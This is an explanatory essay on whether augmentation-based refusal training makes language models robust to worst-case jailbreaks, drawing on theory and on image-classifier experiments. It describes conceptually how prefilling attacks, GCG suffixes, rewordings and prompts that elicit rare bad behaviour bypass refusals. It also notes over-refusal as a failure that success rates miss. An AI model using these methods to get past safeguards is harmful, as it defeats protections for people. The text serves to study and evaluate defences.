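# Does augmentation-based safety training hold up against worst-case adversaries?

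## Average-case robustness, worst-case robustness and augmentation

Augmentation-based safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Developers take the examples from which the model learns to refuse, add versions altered by a rule fixed in advance, and train on the enlarged set. The additions may be rewordings or translations of a harmful request, or harmful answers that break off into a refusal. Engineers have long done something similar for programs that identify objects in pictures, adding blurred, cropped or recoloured copies to the training data. This reduced mistakes on bad photographs but did little against pictures deliberately altered to cause mistakes. The same weakness would matter in refusal training because people who want harmful answers search for wording that works.

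### How a language model refuses, and how it stops refusing

A language model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, training minimises the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the answer's tokens, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the current weights $\theta$.

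Refusal training uses the same methods. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe the usual process, in which developers fine-tune the model on example answers, including refusals, and then adjust it further using preferences between answers. This makes a refusal the probable continuation of a harmful request but doesn't install a separate rule against harm, so a change in the text can make some other continuation more probable.

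A jailbreak is an input or a setting that makes a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or a foreign language, and others append a string of characters found by computer search. In a prefilling attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and writes the first tokens of the answer, typically the opening of a compliant reply, and the model continues from there. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) describe this formally in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. Given a request $x$, the model ordinarily samples its first token from $P(\cdot \mid x)$, but under prefilling it samples its first token from $P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$, where the attacker has chosen all $k$ tokens of $\hat{y}$. Refusal training often raises the probability of refusal words right after a harmful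 request, and prefilling makes the model start generating after that point.

Prefilling has innocent uses. Anthropic's developer page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles and forcing output into a fixed format. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software vendor Agno. No provider can remove prefilling from a model whose weights are public, because whoever runs the model controls the program that picks the tokens.

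### Two objectives, and a model that scores 90% and 0%

Let $y$ now be the right response to a request $x$ (for a harmful request, a refusal), and let $L$ be a loss, a number that grows as the model's output $f_\theta(x)$ departs from $y$. Let $T$ be a set of permitted changes $t$ to the request, and $r$ a probability distribution over that set. A developer who wants the model to cope with changes can choose the weights to minimise either of these quantities:

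$$\text{average case:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim r}\big[\,L(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y)\,\big]$$

$$\text{worst case:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{t\in T}\,L(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y)\,\Big]$$

Both losses average over requests. The average-case loss also averages over the changes to each request, weighting each change by how often $r$ produces it, so a rare failure adds little to the loss. The worst-case loss counts only the most damaging change to each request, however rare it is. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets out both objectives for image classifiers and identifies the average case with data augmentation and the worst case with adversarial training. The names for the corresponding test scores also come from research on image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks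 and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over changes such as noise, blur, fog and compression, and contrasts it with accuracy under the worst small perturbation that an adversary can tailor to the classifier.

An average never exceeds a maximum, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss. The definitions give no guarantee in the other direction, though for images a theory does tie the error rate under random noise to the distance of the nearest error. Take one harmful request and ten rewordings of it, all equally likely, and suppose that the model gives in to the seventh:

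| Rewording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes |

The average-case score is 90%, because the model refuses nine of the ten rewordings. The worst-case score is 0%, because an adversary who can choose the rewording will always pick rewording 7.

The worst-case score also depends on how the failures are spread across requests. If a model is tested on ten rewordings of each of ten requests and fails on ten of the hundred, its average score is 90%. Its worst-case score is 0% if each request has one failure, but 90% if all ten failures belong to a single request, because there are then no failures on the other nine. Real models can fall between these extremes. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) covers more than 3,200 runs with small variations, which preserved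 the meaning, of requests that two GPT-4-series models had refused. Both models refused more than 94% of the time overall, yet about a third of the requests had at least one variation that got past the refusal, often with a partly compliant answer.

Robey and colleagues propose a standard between average-case and worst-case robustness. It counts an input as safe if no more than a share $\rho$ of the possible changes to it cause an error. The model in the table passes at $\rho = 10\%$ and fails at $\rho = 5\%$. The standard seems sensible for camera noise, because nobody chooses the noise to cause errors. It is a poor fit for harmful requests, because an attacker looks for the changes that cause errors, and at $\rho = 10\%$ the standard ignores them if they make up no more than a tenth of the total.

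### Where augmentation ends and adversarial training begins

Augmentation targets the average-case objective by sampling. For images, the developer writes a program that randomly blurs, crops, recolours or blends pictures during training. For refusal training, the developer adds reworded and translated requests, each paired with a refusal, or harmful answers that turn into refusals partway through. Qi and colleagues describe examples of that last kind as data augmentation. The term fits because a random draw, with odds they fixed before training, determines how much of the harmful answer precedes the refusal.

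Adversarial training optimizes for the worst case. At each step, it searches the permitted changes to an input for the one that most raises the current model's loss, then updates the weights on the result. It repeats the search because each update changes where the model is weak. The search is approximate, so even this method trains against an estimate of the worst case. Robey and colleagues list lower accuracy on unaltered inputs among the drawbacks of adversarial training.

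Augmentation and adversarial training differ in how the developer picks the changes, not in the kind of change. DeepAugment, an augmentation method, takes an image-to-image network (a program that turns one picture into another), distorts its internals with hand-written operations, and then passes pictures through it. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses the same sort of network but searches, within a fixed radius, for the distortion of its weights that most increases the classifier's loss. That search makes the method adversarial training, although it is named AdversarialAugment.

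Training on a stored collection of old attacks therefore counts as augmentation, even if an optimiser or a clever person produced every attack in it, because they produced those attacks against an earlier model. The developer samples from the closed collection as from any other distribution and minimises an average over its contents, and no step of the training searches for attacks that work on the new model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction when they criticise defences of this kind. Based on experience with image classifiers, they hold that only training which optimises the perturbations inside the loop has produced meaningful robustness, and then only against the space of attacks that the loop covered. In practice, a developer who rebuilds the collection against the newest model every week is doing something between augmentation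 and worst-case training.

### What the attacker can see and change

A model can be called robust only against an adversary with stated means, and security researchers call the description of those means a threat model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a threat model for jailbreaks three components: a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. For language models, the most important condition is the attacker's access to the model.

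| Access | What the attacker can do | What this lets the attacker search over |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send requests and read answers | Wordings, by hand or with the help of another model |
| Output probabilities | Also see how probable each candidate token was | Wordings, with a numerical score to guide each change |
| The answer's first tokens | Write the opening of the answer | Openings, alone or combined with wordings |
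| Full weights | Read internal states, compute gradients, change the weights | All of the above, plus internal changes and further fine-tuning |

These levels are not strictly ordered. A provider may allow prefilling while hiding the probabilities, and an attacker with only text access can build an attack on another model with public weights and then try it on the target. Benchmarks tend to assume little access. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary who sends one text prompt and sees one response, and it draws all its attacks from techniques already in circulation.

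Computing power belongs in the threat model too. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is an attack that uses gradients to optimise text appended to a request, so it needs the full weights of some model. In the configuration that Nasr and colleagues cite, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for about twenty tokens of text. They still assume an attacker with ample computing power, because they argue that a defence offers no real security if a day of computation on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break it. This standard is demanding for a chatbot whose operator can block suspicious accounts, but it is hard to argue with for a model that anyone can download.

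### How testers count a success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains at least one harmful answer, so it depends on how many attempts each request gets. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $p = 1\%$, for which the chance grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. Comparisons often overlook the number of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, which varies the sampling settings, and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that Huang's method was allowed 392 answers per request, while GCG was allowed only one.

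A judge then decides which answers are harmful. The crudest judge counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while others are trained classifiers or language models with written criteria. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. When Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and tried them on three models, keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0% and a language-model judge gave 2.7%. Many of the responses that keyword matching counted as successes didn't answer the request. Of the 50 responses they reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

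The more answers a tester collects, the more chances the judge has to wrongly flag one as harmful. When Nguyen and colleagues put each of the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B once, without any jailbreak, none of their judges counted any answer as harmful. After 100 tries at each request, at an ordinary randomness setting, the success rate was 50% by the language-model judge and 100% by keywords. Some of that rise is real and some is judge error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents this effect and reports that correcting for the judge's false alarms significantly lowered the success rates of several attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, for a single attempt with a true success rate $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$, where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that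 it wrongly flags. A judge that catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% would measure a true rate of 2% as 6.7%. Small success rates measured after a defence therefore deserve caution, since they may be too high or too low.

Evaluators also need a rule for scoring partial compliance. Maple and colleagues score separately whether an answer treats the harm as acceptable and whether it helps to carry it out, so a response that condemns an act and then explains how to do it still counts as enabling. They also warn that a system can gain resilience by refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak, including harmless requests. A success rate alone does not measure this over-refusal.

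Testers must also choose which attacks to run. Static attacks predate the defence and are reused unchanged, while adaptive attacks are designed or optimised against the defence under test. Suppose a collection of static attacks succeeds on 2% of requests. The real adversary can use all of those attacks and any others that the threat model permits, so the true worst-case rate is at least 2%, judge errors aside, and could be as high as 100%. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with variants of a single attack, which is why *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls for information on how much results vary across an attack's variants. An adaptive attack also gives only a lower bound, but usually a much tighter one, because its designer was trying to maximise the success rate. Nasr and colleagues accept that, as a result, no experiment can prove a defence robust;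 a good evaluation can at most try hard to break it and fail.

### Better than before, or safe against the strongest attacker?

The claim that augmentation makes refusals more robust can mean that a specified attack succeeds less often after the extra training than before it. Comparing the two success rates can settle this if the requests, judge and number of attempts are the same. The claim can also mean that no attacker within a stated threat model will succeed more than rarely. A drop in any one attack's success rate is weak evidence for this stronger claim.

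Which meaning matters depends on the setting. A fall in attack success from 50% to 5% is useful to a provider who sees the traffic and can cut off a user after a few suspicious requests, but someone running a downloaded model can keep trying indefinitely. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, sixty attempts give the attacker about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attack instead works only on a fixed 5% of requests, repeating it doesn't help, and the attacker needs a different attack for the rest. Readers can seldom tell from a single reported percentage which case applies.

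## Theory: why a low average error can leave a worst case close by

For image classifiers under random noise, a formula connects the average case to the worst case. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses it to argue that classifiers fail on noisy photographs often enough to make errors very close to an ordinary photograph unsurprising.

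### A linear classifier under random noise

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an image's pixel values and picks one label if the sum exceeds a threshold and the other label if it doesn't. The threshold is a flat boundary through the space of all possible images. Take an image $x_0$ that the classifier gets right and that lies at distance $d$ from the boundary, so that its nearest error is also $d$ away. Now add Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value independently by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a normal random variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The error rate $\mu$ is the chance that it exceeds $d$:

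$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. When the error rate $\mu$ is below one half, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative, so the distance is positive.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Their example uses small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, which noise of this scale typically moves by $\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54. So the classifier is correct on 99% of random shifts of length 5.54 but fails on a shift of 0.23 in the right direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, so nearly all of the noise moves the image along the boundary rather than towards it.

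Lowering the error rate moves the nearest error away very slowly:

| Error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.128 |
| 1% | 0.233 |
| 0.1% | 0.309 |
| 1.6 in a million | 0.465 |

To double the distance that corresponds to a 1% error rate, a developer has to cut the error rate about 6,000-fold. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run about 1.8 million noisy copies of the image without a single error.

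### What noise errors imply for real networks

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula need not hold for them. Ford and colleagues checked it on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the network erred 1% of the time, then used an optimiser to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

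The formula can be far off for a single image. When noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ was added to a photograph of a panda, the model labeled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 away. A search aimed at a chosen label found an error at a distance of 0.189, and a search that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance.

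The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem of geometry, requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let $E$ be the set of images that a classifier gets wrong, and let $\mu$, again below one half, be the share of noisy copies of $x_0$ that fall in $E$. Then

$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy of } x_0 \text{ to } E \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

and the two sides are equal if the boundary is flat. With a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network.

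This bound applies to noisy copies, and the clean image $x_0$ may be much farther from an error. Suppose a classifier errs only on images more than 5.71 from $x_0$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ pushes about 1% of copies past that radius. A typical copy is 5.54 from $x_0$ and so about 0.17 from an error, while the clean image is 5.71 from one.

The inequality also sets only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. A region of errors beside $x_0$ may be so small that random noise practically never lands in it, so training on noise can raise the limit without moving the nearest error. (Randomised smoothing, which has the classifier vote over many noisy copies, does guarantee a minimum distance.) In the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured, the median distance from noisy images to errors was already near the limit, so that distance could grow only if the networks made fewer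 errors in noise. Reducing those errors isn't easy. A network that they trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ labelled 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

### When training on random changes is enough

Augmentation also has a guarantee, under conditions that Calian and colleagues state. Let $r$ be the distribution from which a developer draws corruptions for training, and $r'$ the unknown distribution of corruptions in use. Their corruption-coverage assumption has two parts. Any set of corruptions with positive probability under $r'$ must also have positive probability under $r$, and corruptions drawn from $r$ must never change an image's correct label. The guarantee also assumes that some setting of the weights classifies every image correctly, and that training always finds the weights with the lowest loss on its data.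 Under these assumptions, training on random corruptions is consistent, meaning that the average error under $r'$ falls to zero as the number of training examples grows without limit.

The two distributions can differ enormously and still satisfy coverage. Suppose a certain kind of fog appears in one training picture in a million but in half of the pictures taken in use. With unlimited data, the classifier would still learn to handle it. But a training set of a million pictures would contain that fog about once, and a classifier that failed on exactly those pictures would have an error rate of one in a million under $r$ and 50% under $r'$.

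An adversary is a more extreme case of the same mismatch, because it uses the worst corruption every time. If corruptions vary continuously, any single one has probability zero under $r$, so a classifier can get it wrong without adding to the average loss. Text is discrete, so $r$ could in principle give every string positive probability, and an average error of exactly zero would then mean no errors anywhere. But a string of twenty tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about one chance in $10^{90}$ of being any particular string, so no real training run comes close to ruling out errors on every string. The developer is left with a small average error and no information about where the remaining errors are.

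An idealised version of Calian and colleagues' adversarial method, which trains on the worst covered corruption, also brings the average loss to zero under both distributions.

### Text has no agreed distance

The distances above are straight-line distances between lists of pixel values, and research on images usually keeps them too small for a person to notice. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) point out in *Mission Impossible* that any change to a prompt is perceptible, so this way of limiting the adversary doesn't carry over to language models. Counting changed words is a poor substitute, because deleting "not" reverses a request with one edit, while a translation replaces every word and keeps the meaning. One could add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent a model's tokens, but most points between those vectors don't correspond to anything a user could type.

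Su and colleagues instead let the adversary change only a prompt's wording, which they call the query, and not what the prompt asks about, which they call the concept. Within this framework they prove that jailbreaks remain possible after safety training, assuming the training leaves the model able to give harmful answers about a harmful concept. As evidence for that assumption, they cite work that extracted such answers just by changing how tokens are sampled. The assumption is plausible for the models of that time, but it already contains much of the conclusion, and the theorem would not apply to a training method that removed those answers.

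### Repeated tries

An attacker who samples at random doesn't need a measure of distance. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ tries, so if a developer makes failures ten times rarer, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries.

Independence is doubtful, though, because requests differ. The same average of 1% per try can lead to very different results:

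| Success rate per try | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63% |
| 2% for half of the requests, 0% for the rest | 43% |
| 10% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% |

If $p$ varies between requests but its average stays fixed, the final figure can only be lower, because $1-(1-p)^K$ flattens as $p$ grows. Similarity between tries often lowers it too, because a model that refuses one version of a story-based jailbreak will probably refuse a close variant. But an attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next try can do much better than random sampling. So the actual success rate after 100 tries could be higher or lower than 63%.

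### A theorem about rare behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, replace luck with construction. They prove that, on certain assumptions, a few well-chosen sentences can make a model's rarest bad behaviour its usual one. They score every sentence from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good) on some behaviour, and they write the distribution of text that the model produces as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

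$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The theorem requires that:

- the bad component has some weight, so $\alpha > 0$, however small;
- the bad component stays bad, so that after any prompt whatever its next sentence has an expected score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number;
- the components stay distinguishable, so that in text drawn from $P_-$ the logarithm of the ratio between each new sentence's probability under $P_-$ and under $P_+$ averages more than $\beta$.

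Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt after which the expected score of the whole model's next sentence is below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and the prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. When a mixture continues a text, each component's initial weight is scaled in proportion to the probability that component assigned to the text so far. The bad component starts at odds of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and every sentence typical of it multiplies those odds by roughly $e^\beta$. After about $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ such sentences the odds are even, and a few more make the bad component dominant.

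From experiments on LLaMA-family models, with behaviours such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. At the values least favourable to the attacker, 30 and 5, the bad component starts with a weight of about $10^{-13}$, yet a prompt of seven sentences is enough at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Making the component a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences. The noise formula behaves similarly, since for small error rates the distance grows only about as fast as the square root of $\log(1/\mu)$. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one also barely helps, because it lengthens the prompt by only $\log(n)/\beta$ sentences, or 1.4 sentences for a thousand answers at $\beta = 5$.

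Wolf and colleagues also tried the construction on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained to be safe. Nobody can extract a bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and fed its sentences to the original. The original began behaving badly after about three sentences, close to the predicted length. A protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the results are only indirect evidence about requests for dangerous help.

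The assumption that the bad component stays bad after every prompt is the hardest to accept. Suppose that a model returns to good behaviour with a probability of at least 90% after any prompt, including one full of harmful text. Score returning as $+1$ and anything else as no worse than $-1$. The expected score is then at least $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ after every prompt, so the theorem's conclusion is false for this model, and the model's distribution can't contain a component that meets all three conditions. The model is protected because its bad behaviour doesn't persist, and the theorem shows that rarity alone would not have been enough. Recovery training, which fine-tunes a model on harmful answers that turn into refusals, aims to end that persistence, so Wolf's theorem doesn't rule it out. But the theorem implies that returning to good behaviour after most harmful texts is insufficient if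 the attacker can find the others.

Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that the mixture is one convenient way among several to model a language model, and that the guarantee covers only the next sentence, whereas a harmful answer may need to run to pages to be useful. They add that capping prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model, though a cap of fewer than seven sentences would make most assistants useless.

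### How far into an answer refusal training reaches

Whether a model switches to refusing after a harmful opening to its response depends on what training changed beyond the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues observed that training changed very little there, and researchers proposed several theories in 2025 and 2026 to explain why.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that lowers the expected harm of the answers a model generates, while a penalty keeps the model near its original state. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the training signal at position $t$ equals the covariance between $h_t$ and the gradient of the log-probability of the token chosen there. If the first $k$ tokens already settle whether the answer will be harmful, later tokens can't change $h_t$, so the covariance is zero. Young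 calls $k$ the harm horizon. More data and better optimisation don't help past this horizon, because the objective provides no training signal there. An attacker who writes more than $k$ tokens of the answer therefore makes the model continue from a point where it was never trained to recover.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a different explanation, which covers fine-tuning on example refusals and on preferences between answers. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training can predict the rest of it, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. Their theorem assumes that the original model gives each later token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, and bounds the gradient of the token probabilities by a constant times $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities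 rose after the first few tokens but settled at around 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the factor $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ is 1, and the bound no longer forces the gradient to be small. Lyu and colleagues therefore present the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. The mechanism is believable, but the theorem doesn't establish it for these two models.

Measurements of depth are also easy to misread. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) measured the KL divergence, or how much two probability distributions differ, between the safety-trained and original versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on. The remaining 0.5 need not reflect any safety. All positions share the same weights, so training that targets the first tokens also shifts the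 later ones, and Young shows that such shifts are uncorrelated with harm past the harm horizon. On Young's account, a better test is how often the model turns to a refusal after a harmful opening.

Young's remedy is a version of recovery training. It adds a penalty whenever the model fails to produce a recovery token, such as "Sorry", after an opening drawn from a chosen distribution $Q$. At the ideal solution, a penalty of weight $b$ adds $b$ to the log-odds of a recovery token. With $b = 5$, a probability of 1% in the original model becomes 60%, but a probability of one in a million becomes only 0.015%. Young's robustness guarantee therefore requires a minimum probability of recovery in the original model, and it holds for almost all openings under $Q$. This is the same coverage assumption as before, applied to openings instead of corruptions. The ideal solution also treats each opening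 as a separate optimization problem. Young warns that finite training may not reach this solution and that a finite network may be unable to represent it. A recovery token also doesn't ensure a refusal, since Young's examples include "I", which can begin almost anything.

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, define safety by the worst case, requiring the highest probability of harmful output over all inputs to stay below a threshold. They model generation as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and prove that enough fine-tuning makes a refusal last with a probability as near to 1 as desired. They treat fine-tuning as a direct adjustment of the chain's transition probabilities and assume that a model never leaves a refusal once it has begun. But Lyu and colleagues found that when they inserted a short harmful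 passage into the middle of a refusal, models often carried on from the passage. They conclude that depth is an incomplete goal and propose searching, during training, for the insertion most likely to make the current model continue harmfully, which turns the method into adversarial training.

A refusal might not need to extend far into the reply if the model made its decision more carefully. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of the request before deciding how to respond. The changes from safety training were spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. Safety then relies less on the first few words, but it still depends on the decision. Overwriting the decision made the reply that followed safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change, although training had also made the reply itself more resistant. An attacker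 who can write the start of the answer may be able to write the decision too.

### What theory leaves to experiment

A single classifier with a 1% error rate and an error 0.23 away shows that a low average error does not guarantee a safe worst case. No theorem here proves that augmentation must fail on a given language model, because each result that suggests it will fail assumes something about the model that only measurement can confirm, such as a bad component that persists after every prompt. The theories do suggest where to measure. If Young is right, recovery training should work well on openings like those in its training data and worst at points where the original model almost never turned back. Young expects those points to be deep inside a harmful answer.

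## Image experiments: gains on common corruptions, little against optimised perturbations

Researchers can measure the gap between average-case and worst-case robustness directly in image classifiers. They corrupt test photographs at random, then search for the most damaging small change to each of the same photographs, and compare how often the network fails. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used networks that are small by current standards, so the error rates are out of date, but the differences between training methods are still informative.

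### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation photographs. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital changes (such as low contrast and JPEG compression). They built CIFAR-10-C the same way from CIFAR-10's test images, which are 32 pixels square and belong to ten classes. They discourage training on these corruptions because they want the score to measure how well a network handles changes it was not trained on.

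Their summary score is the mean corruption error. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $A_{s,c}$ the error rate of AlexNet, an older network, on the same pictures. The score for one corruption is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error is the average of the 15 scores, written as a percentage. The division adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a design that many later experiments use, scored 76.7 after ordinary training.

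On CIFAR-10-C, many researchers report the error rate averaged over all corruptions and severities, without dividing by a baseline network's errors. Others do divide, but use a different baseline network. Readers therefore can't compare mean corruption errors across papers unless they know which scale each paper uses.

### AugMix, step by step

The best-known augmentation method from this period is the one that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) described in *AugMix*. For each training picture, the program does the following:

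1. It draws three chains of operations and applies each to a copy of the picture. A chain has one to three operations, picked at random from a list that includes rotating, shifting and shearing, and the strength of each operation is random too.
2. It averages the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. It averages this blend with the original picture, again in random proportions, which keeps the result from drifting too far from a recognisable image.
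4. It repeats the first three steps to get a second altered copy.

The network then trains on the original and both copies with the loss

$$L(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

where $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the class probabilities that the network gives for the original and the two copies. The first term penalises a wrong label on the original. The second is a consistency loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With $M$ as the average of the three distributions, it equals the mean of the three KL divergences from $M$, and it is zero only if the network gives the same probabilities for all three pictures. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

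AugMix is augmentation in the strict sense because its designers fixed the probabilities for every random choice in advance. To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that overlap with the benchmark, such as contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur.

The gains were large. Averaged over four network designs, the error rate on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.0% to 12.5%, and the error rate on clean pictures fell slightly, from 5.4% to 5.1%. On ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 fell from 80.6 to 68.4. Hendrycks and colleagues also took the method apart, using a network design called Wide ResNet:

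| Training | Error rate on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (flips and crops only) | 26.9% |
| One random chain per picture | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains, without consistency loss | 13.1% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% |

Random variety alone brought almost two thirds of the improvement.

Two other methods appear in most comparisons. DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), distorts two image-to-image networks, one built to sharpen low-resolution pictures and the other to compress pictures. Calian and colleagues count 17 hand-written kinds of distortion for the first network and nine for the second, such as setting weights to zero or flipping their signs. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C to 53.6, a record at the time. AutoAugment uses a computer search to choose a mixture of ordinary picture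 operations. It is still augmentation because the search selects operations that improve accuracy on clean pictures, not ones that make the current network fail.

### Why training on noise can hurt performance in fog

An augmentation method can improve a model's average performance across corruptions and still reduce its performance on some of them. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared four kinds of training on CIFAR-10-C. They set the mean corruption error of ordinary training to 100. The other columns give accuracy, so higher is better.

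| Training | Mean corruption error | Average accuracy | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 77% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Gaussian noise | 98 | 83% | 92% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial training | 108 | 81% | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| AutoAugment | 64 | 86% | 78% | 95% | 95% |

In the first two columns, adversarial training does worse than ordinary training on mean corruption error but better on plain accuracy, because mean corruption error averages ratios of error rates. For example, training on Gaussian noise cut the error rate on shot noise (the grain of a dim photograph) from 32% to 8%, a ratio of about 0.24, but raised the error rate in fog from 10% to 28%, a ratio of 2.8. A large ratio on one corruption that the ordinary network handled well can thus cancel several improvements elsewhere. Plain accuracy weights every error equally. Both measures are valid, but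 whether a method "improves corruption robustness" can depend on which one is used.

Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off through spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry an image's broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry its texture and grain. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low ones. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail. This helps it against noise and some kinds of blur, but makes it depend more on the broad patterns that fog and low contrast disturb.

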